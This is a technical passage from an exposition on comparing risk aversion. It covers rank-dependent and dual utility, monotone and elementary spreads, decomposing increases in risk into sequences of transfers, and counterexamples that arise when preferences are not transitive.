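Under expected utility, these restricted spreads matter only for comparing people, because anyone who dislikes one kind dislikes them all. That changes in rank-dependent utility, the source of several earlier examples. Quiggin introduced the model in 1982. It partly answers an objection by the economist Maurice Allais, who saw no reason why a single function should describe both the value of sure money and the attitude to risk. A rank-dependent person has a utility function u and a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. With the amounts sorted so that x₁ is the worst, the payoff's value is

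u(x₁) + w(p₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If u(x) = x, it is Yaari's dual theory, in which the attitude to risk comes entirely from the weights.

In the dual theory, each kind of risk aversion corresponds to a condition on w.

| The person dislikes | Condition |
|---|---|
| any risky payoff compared with its mean (weak risk aversion) | w(p) ≤ p for every p |
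| monotone spreads | w(p) ≤ p for every p |
| left-monotone spreads | (1 − w(p))/(1 − p) never falls as p rises |
| right-monotone spreads | w(p)/p never falls as p rises |
| all spreads (strong risk aversion) | w is convex |

Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that each condition is still sufficient when u is concave instead of linear. The two middle conditions describe how a person treats rare events. Someone who follows the dual theory would pay (1 − w(p))/(1 − p) times the fair premium to insure fully against a loss with probability 1 − p. If that ratio never falls as p rises, they accept a proportionally higher mark-up for rarer losses, as risk-averse expected-utility maximisers do. The corresponding ratio for lottery prizes is w(p)/p.

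Suppose Ann follows the dual theory with w(¼) = 0.1, w(½) = 0.4 and w(¾) = 0.6, and straight lines between these points. Her weights on four sorted amounts, from worst to best, are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. She values f at 42 and the four spreads in the first table at 39.5, 41, 41 and 43. Her w satisfies every condition except convexity, so she dislikes all monotone, left-monotone and right-monotone spreads. But she prefers the elementary spread in the last row to f, because it widens the middle step, which she weights at 0.4, and narrows the steps on either side, whose weights average 0.35.

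Suppose Bob, like Ann, follows the dual theory, and let g = f + z be a monotone spread of f. The price of removing z is minus the value of z, and no step in z is negative, so lower weights always mean a higher price. Bob therefore pays at least as much as Ann to remove every monotone spread exactly when w_B(p) ≤ w_A(p) for every p. The weak definition gives the same condition. The strong definition gives the stronger condition that w_B − w_A is convex.

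### Greediness and pessimism

With both u and w in play, the notions separate further. Strong risk aversion requires a concave u and a convex w, as Chew, Karni and Safra proved in 1987. For monotone spreads the two functions can compensate for each other, and Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, found the exact rate of exchange. Their index of greediness is the largest factor by which marginal utility ever rises as a person gets richer:

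G = the supremum of u′(x)/u′(y) over all x ≥ y.

It equals 1 when u is concave and exceeds 1 otherwise. Their index of pessimism is the smallest factor by which the person inflates the odds against winning:

P = the infimum over p of [(1 − w(p))/w(p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p].

A person dislikes every monotone spread if and only if P ≥ G.

The simplest monotone spread shows where the condition comes from. Suppose a payoff gives y with probability 1 − p and a larger amount x with probability p. We lower y by a small amount pε and raise x by (1 − p)ε, which keeps the mean fixed. The loss in value is about (1 − w(p)) · u′(y) · pε and the gain is about w(p) · u′(x) · (1 − p)ε. The loss is at least as large as the gain when u′(x)/u′(y) is no greater than the factor by which w inflates the odds against x. This holds for every x, y and p only if P is at least G. The harder half of the proof shows that this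 condition is also sufficient, because a sequence of similar spreads can produce any monotone spread between payoffs with finitely many values.

For example, w(p) = p/(2 − p) doubles the odds against winning, so an even chance counts as one in three and P = 2. For sums between 0 and 1, the utility function x + x²/2 has marginal utility rising from 1 to 2, so G = 2. A person with both functions dislikes all monotone spreads, although each extra unit of money is worth more to them than the last. Chateauneuf and colleagues stress that no degree of pessimism could make this person strongly risk averse.

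Weak risk aversion is compatible with even more greediness. Suppose u(x) = x² and w(p) = p², for non-negative amounts. Marginal utility starts at zero, so G is infinite, while P is only 2. Yet Cohen reports a result that implies this person is weakly risk averse. The certainty equivalent is √3, or about 1.73, for an even chance of 1 or 3, and exactly 2 for an even chance of 0 or 4. Neither exceeds the mean of 2, but the person prefers the second payoff, which is a monotone spread of the first. This person is therefore weakly more risk averse than a risk-neutral one but fails the comparison on monotone spreads.

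### Spreads that pull on one end

*Risk-insurance parity* (Côté, Wang and Wu, 2025, revised November 2026) adds two more notions between weak and strong risk aversion. A right-handle spread makes the worst outcome worse and raises other outcomes to keep the mean fixed. A left-handle spread makes the best outcome better at the expense of others. The names seem reversed because the paper counts losses as positive, which puts the worst outcome at the right-hand end. In the first table, (10, 40, 70, 80) is a right-handle spread of f and (20, 30, 60, 90) is a left-handle spread.

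Someone averse to right-handle spreads fears the worst case but may enjoy small gambles, like a homeowner who insures the house and also places small bets. Someone averse to left-handle spreads would choose a cheap lottery ticket with a small jackpot over an expensive one with a large jackpot and the same expected gain. Côté and colleagues consider the second attitude less natural for insurance. They arrived at the two notions by asking which attitudes go with contracts that have only a deductible or only an upper limit.

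Every right-handle spread is left-monotone, but (10, 35, 65, 90) is left-monotone and not right-handle, because it also lowers the second-worst amount. Aversion to right-handle spreads is therefore a weaker requirement in general than aversion to left-monotone spreads. In the dual theory, the two requirements put the same condition on w. Aversion to left-handle spreads and aversion to right-monotone spreads also share a condition there. Ann's weights satisfy both conditions. Anyone in the dual theory whose weights satisfy both is willing to mix two equally good payoffs that move in opposite directions, whereas a strongly risk-averse person is willing to mix any two equally good payoffs.

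### Where to draw the line

The best argument for the middle notions is that they are exactly the conditions some problems require. Suppose a shopper pays 4 for each price quote and stops at the first acceptable one. If quotes of 20, 40, 60 and 80 are equally likely, the best plan is to wait for 20, which takes four quotes and costs 36 in all, on average. If the quotes are 20, 30, 70 and 80, the shopper should also accept 30, which lowers the expected total to 33 and the average number of quotes to two. It seems odd that more varied prices lead to less searching. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the expected amount of search never falls, whatever a quote costs, if and only if the new prices are riskier in Jewitt's sense. With quotes of 10, 40, 70 and 80, which are riskier in this sense, the shopper still takes four quotes and pays 26 in all, on average.

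Cohen credits Chateauneuf with another example, about inequality. Four people earn 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a transfer of 50 from the third to the second leaves both with 950. Inequality has fallen by the usual test, but the poorest person gains nothing while someone better off does, and the richest gives up nothing. Reversing a monotone spread avoids both objections. For example, the original incomes could become 850, 925, 975 and 1,050.

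Yet these examples call for different classes of spread, so it is hard to see why a general definition of "more risk averse" should be restricted to any one of them. Chateauneuf and colleagues acknowledge that none of their orders settles every question. They also suspect that a further order accounts for people like Ann, who dislike both left-monotone and right-monotone spreads but not all spreads. Under expected utility, the case for monotone spreads is strongest, since they are the widest class on which prices follow Pratt's ranking for everyone who likes money. That case is weaker if we consider only risk averters, because for them prices follow the ranking on Jewitt's wider class.

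Defenders of monotone spreads can reply that other changes in risk should be rare where people design their own contracts. *Co-monotone allocations, Bickel-Lehmann dispersion and the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion* (1994) proves that, however people divide a random total, they can replace the division with one in which every share rises with the total and no risk averter is worse off. Suppose two partners share a total that is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The first gets 20 when the total is 20 and 10 when it is 60, which leaves the second with 0 or 50. If the first instead gets 10 or 20 and the second 10 or 40, the first partner's distribution is unchanged and the second's is less risky. But people also reduce risks that no partner shares, for instance by giving up a small gamble while a larger risk remains. Those reductions need not be monotone, so they still require Ross's condition.

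## Carrying the comparison along a sequence of spreads

The strong definition covers every pair of payoffs in which f is less risky than g, which is too many to check one by one. Elementary spreads are easier to handle because each changes only two states. Suppose that every increase in risk is a sequence of elementary spreads, and that Bob would pay at least as much as Ann to undo each one. Then he would also pay at least as much as she would to undo the whole sequence. The proof takes some care, because what people will pay to undo one spread can depend on what they have already paid to undo another.

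### Breaking an increase in risk into elementary spreads

Rothschild and Stiglitz wanted "riskier" to be transitive: if g is riskier than f, and h is riskier than g, then h should be riskier than f. This is a requirement on a relation between payoffs, and it is separate from the transitivity of anybody's preference. Elementary spreads on their own do not meet it. Consider the sequence

(1, 2, 3, 6) → (0, 2, 4, 6) → (0, 1, 4, 7).

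The first step takes 1 from state 1 and gives it to state 3, and the next takes 1 from state 2 and gives it to state 4. Together they change all four states, so no single elementary spread leads from (1, 2, 3, 6) to (0, 1, 4, 7).

Rothschild and Stiglitz use a broader notion of a single spread, but it has the same problem. When one payoff is a single spread of another, the riskier payoff is more likely to be at most x when x is below some level, and less likely when x is above it. They note that two spreads in a row can break this pattern. For example, (1, 1, 5, 5) becomes (0, 2, 5, 5) and then (0, 2, 4, 6). Compared with the first payoff, the last is more likely to be at most x when x is just above 0 or 4, and less likely when x is just above 1 or 5.

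They therefore call g riskier than f if a sequence of spreads leads from f to g, at least approximately, and look for a test of whether such a sequence exists. When the states are equally likely, the test is the running-total test from the first section.

| Payoff | Total of worst 1 | Worst 2 | Worst 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| (0, 2, 4, 6) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
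| (0, 1, 4, 7) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

An elementary spread never raises a running total. If it moves δ from one state to another with a higher payoff, the totals between the two fall by δ and the others stay the same. If this changes the order of the states, we have to sort them again. Sorting can lower the totals further but never raise them, because the running total at k is the smallest sum of payoffs over any k states.

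The converse is harder. We need to show that if f passes the test against g, a finite sequence of elementary spreads leads from f to g. The following algorithm finds one:

1. Sort both payoffs from worst to best and compare them state by state.
2. Find the first state in which the current payoff is above its target in g.
3. Find the next state in which it is below its target.
4. Move money from the state above target to the state below target until one of them reaches its target.
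5. Repeat until the payoffs match.

To get from (1, 2, 3, 6) to (0, 1, 4, 7), the algorithm first moves 1 from state 1, which is 1 too high, to state 3, which is 1 too low. It then moves 1 from state 2 to state 4 for the same reason, which gives the sequence above.

The algorithm can always make another transfer until every state reaches its target. The first state that differs from its target must be above it, since otherwise f would have the lower running total there. Both payoffs have the same overall total, so some later state must be below its target. Each transfer is an elementary spread because the giving state has never received anything, the receiving state has never given anything, and the receiving state initially paid at least as much as the giving state. Each transfer brings at least one state to its target, and the last brings two, so n states need at most n − 1 spreads.

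If f and g order the states differently from lowest to highest amount, we also need steps that swap the amounts in two states. For example, to get from (1, 2, 3, 6) to (7, 0, 1, 4), we can first move to (0, 1, 4, 7) and then swap amounts until we reach (7, 0, 1, 4). Someone with a law-invariant preference is indifferent to these swaps.

Rothschild and Stiglitz gave a similar construction, working with probabilities instead of states. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) reported an error in the original article in their comment, *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, and showed that the conclusions still hold with a modified construction. The original construction gives the right sequence for (1, 2, 3, 6) and (0, 1, 4, 7). But for (2, 3, 5) and (0, 4, 6), its first step assigns a probability of −1/3 to the outcome 1. Moving money between states avoids this problem, because every intermediate result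 is a payoff. In this example, the algorithm goes from (2, 3, 5) to (1, 4, 5) and then to (0, 4, 6).

The theorem is older than its use in the study of risk. Mathematicians usually state it in reverse, with transfers from larger amounts to smaller ones, called Robin Hood or Pigou–Dalton transfers. *Strict Log-concavity of k-coloured Partitions* (2025) uses it to study ways of writing a whole number as a sum, and credits the hard direction to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who built on work by Muirhead. *Diversity as Majorization* (2026) adapts it to transfers toward unequal target shares. It shifts each distribution so that the target becomes an equal split, applies the theorem, and shifts back.

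*The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1 Vector majorization and the permutohedron* (2021) writes a single transfer as a weighted average of two amounts. In our example, (0, 2, 4, 6) is five-sixths of (0, 1, 4, 7) plus one-sixth of (0, 7, 4, 1), which is the same payoff with two states swapped. Undoing a spread therefore means mixing a payoff with a rearranged copy of itself. Someone with a law-invariant preference finds the payoff and its copy equally good, so if they always like to mix equally good payoffs, they like to undo every elementary spread.

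### One person's ranking along a sequence

When Ann is risk neutral, we only need to know whether Bob ranks the less risky payoff at least as high as the riskier one. Let h₀, h₁, …, hₘ be a sequence in which each payoff is an elementary spread of the one before it. If Bob ranks h₀ at least as high as h₁, h₁ at least as high as h₂, and so on, then by transitivity he ranks h₀ at least as high as hₘ. This argument does not use monotonicity.

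Côté and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough to make Bob strongly risk averse if his preference is also continuous. Whenever a payoff pays different amounts in two equally likely events, there must be at least one transfer from the higher amount to the lower, of at most half the difference, that Bob finds at least as good as leaving the payoff alone.

To see why, suppose the two amounts are 0 and 8. Bob accepts some transfer that narrows the difference, say to 6. The assumption also applies to this new payoff, so he accepts a further transfer, and by transitivity he ranks the result at least as high as the original. The differences might shrink ever more slowly, for example to 5, 4.5 and 4.25, and approach 4 without reaching it. But continuity implies that he ranks the payoff with a difference of 4 at least as high as the original, and by the assumption he accepts another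 transfer from there. The process therefore can't stop before the difference is zero. An earlier result by Dillenberger and Segal implies that anyone who always accepts complete equalisation of this kind is strongly risk averse.

The corresponding claim for spreads is false. Côté and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks payoffs by the average of x² − x⁴. This person dislikes a large enough spread of any payoff, because x⁴ eventually outgrows x². Compared with a sure 0, which scores 0, an even chance of winning or losing 2 scores −12. But an even chance of winning or losing 0.5 scores 0.1875, so the person likes the smaller spread. Narrowing a difference step by step passes through or approaches every stage on the way to zero, but a person can dislike one large spread without ever considering the smaller ones.

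### Payoffs with infinitely many values

The algorithm needs a finite number of equally likely states. For other distributions, Rothschild and Stiglitz replace the running totals with areas. Let F(x) and G(x) be the probabilities that f and g pay at most x, and let

T(y) = ∫ [G(x) − F(x)] dx,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible amount up to y. The payoff f is less risky than g if T(y) is never negative and equals zero at the highest possible amount.

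They then approximate both distributions by distributions that have finitely many outcomes, satisfy the same conditions and can be linked by a finite number of spreads. Their proof requires all amounts to lie in a bounded interval, and they left the extension beyond this case open because they expected "delicate convergence problems of little economic interest". *Increasing Risk: Some Direct Constructions* (Machina and Pratt, 1997) later used a more general definition of a spread to construct a sequence of spreads directly between any two ranked distributions.

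Maccheroni and colleagues use an approximation that works well with switching prices. They arrange each payoff from worst to best, divide the probability scale into 2, 4, 8 or more equal parts, and replace the amounts in each part with their average. Suppose that f is spread evenly between 40 and 60, and g between 0 and 100. With four parts, they become

f₄ = (42.5, 47.5, 52.5, 57.5) and g₄ = (12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5).

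Averaging within a part leaves the running totals unchanged at the boundaries between parts, so f₄ is still less risky than g₄. The algorithm can link them with three elementary spreads. More parts give a better approximation but may require more spreads.

Suppose Bob pays at least as much as Ann to move from each approximation of g to the corresponding approximation of f. The same is then true for g and f themselves if both preferences are continuous, because each person's prices converge to their price for moving from g to f, and an inequality that holds at every stage also holds in the limit. For example, if Bob ranks payoffs by the mean minus 0.01 times the variance, his price for the approximate swap is 7.5 with four parts, 7.875 with eight and about 7.97 with sixteen, approaching his price of 8 for moving from g to f. Because of law invariance, it doesn't matter that we arranged the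 payoffs from worst to best.

Without continuity, the last step can fail. Suppose Bob is risk neutral. Ann also values payoffs at their mean, but subtracts 1 if no single amount has a positive probability. Her preference is law-invariant, transitive, monotone and translation-invariant. For payoffs with finitely many values, her valuations match Bob's, so neither would pay to undo a spread. But Ann values a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 100 at 49, so she would pay 1 to replace it with a sure 50, while Bob would pay nothing. Approximating this payoff by payoffs with finitely many values does not reveal the difference.

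### When prices add up

Now let both Ann and Bob care about risk, and suppose first that their preferences are translation-invariant. The price of moving from g to f is then U(f) − U(g). For a sequence h₀, h₁, h₂,

ρ(h₂, h₀) = U(h₀) − U(h₂) = [U(h₀) − U(h₁)] + [U(h₁) − U(h₂)] = ρ(h₁, h₀) + ρ(h₂, h₁).

The price of undoing both spreads is the sum of the prices of undoing each. For example, suppose Ann and Bob again use the worst-half rule, with λ = 0.2 for Ann and λ = 0.6 for Bob.

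| Payoff | Worst-half average | Ann's price for undoing the last spread | Bob's price for undoing the last spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ = (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | | |
| h₁ = (−2, 0, 0, 2) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| h₂ = (−2, −1, 1, 2) | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ann would pay 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to move from h₂ to h₀, and Bob would pay 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If Bob's price is at least Ann's for each elementary spread, his total is at least hers for any sequence of them.

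Additivity can also turn the strong definition into a short list of inequalities. Suppose a person scores n sorted amounts by their weighted sum, with weights w₁, …, wₙ from worst to best. Let Dₖ be the amount by which f's running total exceeds g's after k states. The price of moving from g to f is then

(w₁ − w₂) · D₁ + (w₂ − w₃) · D₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ) · Dₙ₋₁.

When f is less risky, no Dₖ is negative, so Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann if his weight falls by at least as much as hers between each amount and the next better one. The condition is also necessary, because a spread between two neighbouring amounts that keeps their order makes only one of the Dₖ positive. For equally likely states, this is the previous section's condition that the difference between Bob's and Ann's weighting functions be convex. In the worst-half family with four states, only the fall from the second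 weight to the third matters, and it equals λ/2. The running total of h₀ exceeds that of h₂ by 3 after two states, which again gives prices of 0.3 and 0.9.

### When prices do not add up

Prices add up in this way for every sequence of payoffs only if the preference is translation-invariant. To show this, we take g, 0 and f as the sequence, so that additivity gives

ρ(g, f) = ρ(g, 0) + ρ(0, f).

The first term on the right is −U(g). The second is U(f), because ρ(f, 0) + ρ(0, f) = ρ(f, f) = 0 by additivity. So every price is a difference between certainty equivalents. Anyone would pay exactly c to move from f to f + c, so U(f + c) = U(f) + c.

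Logarithmic utility shows what happens otherwise. Suppose Bob has utility ln x and consider

h₀ = (4, 4, 4, 4), h₁ = (2, 4, 4, 6) and h₂ = (2, 3, 5, 6).

His certainty equivalent for h₁ is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 6, or 3.722, so he would pay 0.278 to move from h₁ to h₀. He would pay 0.055 to move from h₂ to h₁. These prices add up to 0.332 before rounding. But his certainty equivalent for h₂ is 3.663, so he would pay 0.337 to move from h₂ to h₀ directly.

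The missing 0.005 comes from a wealth effect. If Bob starts with h₂ and pays 0.055 for h₁, he is 0.055 poorer in every state when he considers the remaining risk. With logarithmic utility, he dislikes a given risk more when he is poorer, so he would now pay 0.282 to remove the remaining risk.

The prices of the two steps can also add up to more than the direct price. With utility 20x − x², for amounts below 10, a person minds a given risk less when they are poorer. The two steps then have prices of 0.1644 and 0.0415, which add up to 0.2059, while the direct price is 0.2048.

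We can correct for the wealth effect exactly. Suppose someone holds hₖ₊₁, and let η = ρ(hₖ₊₁, hₖ) be the price of undoing the last spread. By definition, hₖ − η is as good as hₖ₊₁. Now let s be the price this person would pay, after paying η, to undo all the remaining spreads:

s = ρ(hₖ − η, h₀ − η).

By definition, h₀ − η − s is as good as hₖ − η. Transitivity makes h₀ − (η + s) as good as hₖ₊₁, so η + s is a price for the whole move. Monotonicity and transitivity allow only one such price, and therefore

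ρ(hₖ₊₁, h₀) = η + ρ(hₖ − η, h₀ − η).

For Bob, this is 0.055 + 0.282 = 0.337.

### The induction

This identity does not immediately let us compare Ann with Bob, because if each of them pays their own price for the last spread, they face the remaining spreads with different reductions in wealth. The strong definition compares their prices only when both hold the same payoff. The proof by Maccheroni and colleagues solves this problem by charging both of them Bob's price.

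They assume that Bob pays at least as much as Ann to undo any elementary spread. This includes spreads of hₖ − x for every sure amount x, because if hₖ₊₁ is an elementary spread of hₖ, then hₖ₊₁ − x is an elementary spread of hₖ − x. They then prove by induction on k that

ρ_B(hₖ − x, h₀ − x) ≥ ρ_A(hₖ − x, h₀ − x) for every x.

For k = 1, this is the assumption about a single spread. If the step instead swaps two states, law invariance makes h₁ − x as good as h₀ − x for both people, so zero is a price for each of them. By monotonicity and transitivity, it is the only price.

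Now suppose the claim holds for k, and fix some x. Let η_A and η_B be Ann's and Bob's prices for moving from hₖ₊₁ − x to hₖ − x. Let s_A and s_B be their prices for the rest of the move, from hₖ − x − η_B to h₀ − x − η_B, after both have paid η_B. The table lists each line of the proof and the properties it uses.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | η_B ≥ η_A | The assumption about single spreads, or law invariance for a swap |
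| 2 | Ann ranks hₖ₊₁ − x at least as high as hₖ − x − η_B | She is indifferent at the price η_A, and η_B is no lower: monotonicity and transitivity |
| 3 | Ann finds h₀ − x − η_B − s_A as good as hₖ − x − η_B | Definition of s_A |
| 4 | Ann ranks hₖ₊₁ − x at least as high as h₀ − x − η_B − s_A | Lines 2 and 3: transitivity |
| 5 | ρ_A(hₖ₊₁ − x, h₀ − x) ≤ η_B + s_A | Line 4: monotonicity and transitivity |
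| 6 | s_A ≤ s_B | The claim for k, with x + η_B in place of x |
| 7 | η_B + s_B = ρ_B(hₖ₊₁ − x, h₀ − x) | The identity for Bob: monotonicity and transitivity |

Lines 5, 6 and 7 together show that Ann's price for the whole move is at most Bob's.

Line 5 follows from line 4 by contradiction. Ann's price is defined so that she finds hₖ₊₁ − x exactly as good as h₀ − x − ρ_A(hₖ₊₁ − x, h₀ − x). If that price were above η_B + s_A, monotonicity would make h₀ − x − η_B − s_A strictly better for her than hₖ₊₁ − x, which would contradict line 4.

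We can illustrate the argument numerically by giving Ann utility √x and keeping Bob's ln x. All the amounts lie between 1.9 and 6. The highest is less than four times the lowest, so Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann over this range. For the move from h₂ = (2, 3, 5, 6) to h₀ = (4, 4, 4, 4), with x = 0, the prices are as follows.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Price for moving from h₂ to h₁ | 0.030 | 0.055 |
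| Price for moving from h₁ to h₀ after paying 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.282 |
| Price for moving from h₂ to h₀ | 0.166 | 0.337 |

Ann would pay only 0.030 for the first move, so if she has to pay 0.055, she would rather have kept h₂. After that payment, she would pay up to 0.137 for the rest of the move. The total of 0.192 is therefore more than the 0.166 she would pay for the whole move directly. Bob would pay 0.055 and then 0.282, which are at least as high as the 0.055 and 0.137 in Ann's total.

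The proof uses monotonicity and transitivity for both people. It also requires both preferences to be priced, since otherwise η and s might not exist. It uses law invariance only for steps that swap states. It does not use continuity, which matters only when we go from finitely many outcomes to infinitely many. Neither person has to respect dominance, so the result also covers people whose preferences are given by the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

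For equally likely states, Bob is therefore strongly more risk averse than Ann exactly when he would pay at least as much as she would to undo each elementary spread. Checking only very small spreads is enough, because moving δ from one state to another is the same as moving δ/100 a hundred times. Maccheroni and colleagues derive the inequality for a single spread from what Ann and Bob would pay for insurance contracts, then use the induction to connect insurance with the strong definition.

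### Why the comparison must hold at every level of wealth

Line 6 is the reason for including every sure amount x. Even to compare Ann and Bob only at x = 0, the proof uses how they compare when both are poorer by η_B. For a longer sequence, it also uses how they compare after a second payment, and so on.

It is not enough for one person to pay more at each step when both start from the original payoffs. Suppose we compare Bob, who still has logarithmic utility, with Carol, who scores four amounts, sorted from worst to best, with the weights 0.3195, 0.2775, 0.2225 and 0.1805.

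| Move | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| From h₁ to h₀ | 0.2776 | 0.278 |
| From h₂ to h₁ | 0.0548 | 0.055 |
| From h₂ to h₀ | 0.3372 | 0.333 |

Carol would pay slightly more than Bob for each step separately, but less than Bob for the whole move. Her preference is translation-invariant, so her prices for the two steps add up to her price for the whole move. Bob's price for the move from h₁ to h₀ rises once he has paid for the move from h₂ to h₁. If both were 0.055 poorer, Bob would pay 0.282 for the move from h₁ to h₀, while Carol would still pay 0.278. An economist who observed only their prices for the separate steps could wrongly conclude that Carol would also pay more for the whole move.

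The induction works for any class of spreads, elementary or not, as long as every step in the sequence belongs to the class and a spread stays in the class when we subtract a sure amount from both payoffs. The first condition can fail for some of the restricted spreads from the previous section. For example, the change from (10, 10, 20) to (9, 9, 22) is a right-handle spread because it lowers only the worst outcome. To build it from elementary spreads, we might first take 1 from state 1 and reach (9, 10, 21). The next spread then has to take 1 from state 2, which no longer has the worst outcome, so that spread is not right-handle. Côté and colleagues point out that such changes cannot be broken into elementary spreads of the same kind. So even if Bob pays at least as much as Ann to undo every elementary right-handle spread, we cannot use the induction for this change.

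## What fails without transitivity

The induction in the previous section assumed that Ann and Bob both have transitive preferences. If either doesn't, Bob can pay more than Ann to undo every elementary spread and still not be even weakly more risk averse than she is.

### Three relations that can be transitive

The word "transitive" applies to three relations in this subject, and only one of them is in doubt here.

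"Riskier than" is a transitive relation between payoffs, whatever anyone prefers, because it requires an inequality between expectations for every concave function, and inequalities between numbers are transitive. Rothschild and Stiglitz also prove that two payoffs can each be less risky than the other only if they have the same distribution.

"More risk averse than" is a transitive relation between people under the strong definition, because if Bob would pay at least as much as Ann for every reduction in risk, and Carol at least as much as Bob, then Carol would pay at least as much as Ann. As we saw, the relation is also transitive under the weak definition, even among people whose own preferences are not transitive.

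A single person's preferences between payoffs may not be transitive. Bob might rank f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, but not f at least as high as h. Regret theory is one of several models that allow this.

### A cycle made of single spreads

Suppose there are n equally likely states and Bob's switching price is

ρ_B(g,f) = mean(f) − mean(g) + s(g,f).

He ranks f at least as high as g when this price is zero or positive. To find s, we subtract each payoff's mean from it, so that both average zero, and then compare their risk.

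| After subtracting the means | s(g,f) |
|---|---|
| g is one elementary spread away from f, up to a rearrangement of the states | +1 |
| g is riskier than f, but two or more spreads away | −1 |
| f is one elementary spread away from g, up to a rearrangement | −1 |
| f is riskier than g, but two or more spreads away | +1 |
| neither is riskier, or both have the same distribution | 0 |

So Bob would pay 1 to undo a single spread, but would need 1 in compensation to give up a payoff several spreads away from the safer one.

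These are switching prices. Subtracting r from f lowers its mean by r and leaves s unchanged, so f − r is as good as g for exactly one r, namely ρ_B(g,f). Bob's preference is law-invariant, because payoffs with the same distribution have equal means and s is zero for them. It is monotone, because he would pay exactly c to move from f to f + c. It is also translation-invariant, because adding c to both payoffs changes neither the difference in means nor s.

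We use three payoffs from the previous section: h₀ = (0, 0, 0, 0), h₁ = (−2, 0, 0, 2) and h₂ = (−2, −1, 1, 2).

| Bob holds | He is offered | Spreads between them | His price | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | h₀ | one | 1 | h₀ |
| h₂ | h₁ | one | 1 | h₁ |
| h₂ | h₀ | two | −1 | h₂ |

Bob prefers h₀ to h₁, h₁ to h₂, and h₂ to h₀.

Let Ann be risk neutral, so that her price for any reduction in risk is zero. Bob's price for undoing an elementary spread is 1, regardless of the spread's size or his wealth, so he satisfies the induction's assumption about single spreads. But h₀ pays the mean of h₂ for certain, and Ann is indifferent between the two, while Bob strictly prefers h₂. He is therefore not weakly more risk averse than Ann, and so not strongly more risk averse either.

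Such a cycle can occur with three states, as (0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 2) show, but not with two. With two equally likely states, a single spread turns any payoff into any riskier one, up to a rearrangement, so there are no sequences of several spreads for Bob to treat differently.

### Where the proof breaks

The induction added Bob's price for undoing the last spread to his price for undoing the rest. Here he would pay 1 to move from h₂ to h₁, and then another 1 to move to h₀. So he finds a sure −2 as good as h₁ − 1, and h₁ − 1 as good as h₂. If his preferences were transitive, he would find a sure −2 as good as h₂, but he would pay 3 to have h₂ instead of the sure −2.

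It is also not enough for Bob alone to be transitive. Suppose that Bob is now risk neutral and that Ann has the preference above with every sign of s reversed. She would have to be paid 1 to give up a single spread, but would pay 1 to undo a longer sequence of spreads. For each single spread, Bob's price of 0 is therefore higher than her price of −1. For the move from h₂ to h₀, however, Ann would pay 1 and Bob nothing. Every step of the proof about Bob is still valid, but the step that carries Ann's ranking from one payoff to the next fails.

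### Respect for dominance and continuity do not help

One might blame the failure on other peculiarities of Bob's preference. For instance, he does not respect dominance. The payoff (−0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0) can lose money but never make any, yet Bob would pay 0.8 to have it instead of a sure 0, because it is two spreads away from its mean of −0.2.

We can repair this by making s smaller when the payoffs are close together. We subtract each payoff's mean, sort the results and compare them position by position. Let D be the smaller of the largest amount by which f's values exceed g's and the largest amount by which g's exceed f's. We then replace ±1 in the table by ±D/2. If f is lower than g in some states and higher in none, its mean is lower by at least D, so an s of D/2 cannot make Bob prefer f. He now respects dominance and would still pay to undo every single spread. His prices for the three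 moves become 1, 0.5 and −1, so the cycle remains.

Bob's preference also isn't continuous. For every small ε > 0, the payoff (−2, −ε, ε, 2) is two spreads away from a sure 0, so Bob would need compensation to give it up. At ε = 0, it is only one spread away, so he would pay to get rid of it.

A continuous preference can have the same kind of cycle. Let t = variance(g) − variance(f), and let

s(g,f) = t − 2t³.

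The preference is still law-invariant, monotone and translation-invariant. The payoffs (0, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) have variances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Each payoff after the first is one elementary spread away from the one before, and the price of undoing either spread is 0.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. The price of moving directly from the last payoff to the first is 1 − 2 = −1.

This version of Bob dislikes only small spreads, those that raise the variance by less than about 0.71. He would need 14 to exchange (−2, 0, 0, 2) for a sure 0, although the two are a single spread apart. So, unlike the first Bob, he isn't more averse than a risk-neutral Ann to every elementary spread. But his preferences show that checking small spreads is no longer enough. We could build (−2, 0, 0, 2) from a sure 0 in a hundred steps that each move 0.02. He would pay something to undo each step, yet he would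 demand 14 to undo them all at once.

With a slightly longer formula, we can have both continuity and a dislike of every elementary spread. Again subtract the means, and pair each amount in f with one amount in g. Add up the sizes of the differences within the pairs, and subtract twice the largest of them. Let N be the smallest result that any pairing gives, and let

s(g,f) = t × (1 − N).

The differences add up to zero, so the largest is at most half of their total size, and N is never negative. For a single spread, some pairing leaves only the differences −δ and δ, so N is zero and the price is t, which is positive. Between (0, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), the four differences each have size 1, so N = 4 − 2 = 2 and s = −1. The three prices are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This Bob's preferences are continuous and he would pay to undo any one spread, but he prefers a bet that wins or loses 1, built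 from two spreads, to a sure 0.

### Certainty equivalents stop ranking payoffs

The first Bob has exactly one certainty equivalent for each payoff: 0 for h₀, −1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. He prefers h₁ to h₂, although ranking the payoffs by their certainty equivalents would put h₂ first and h₁ last.

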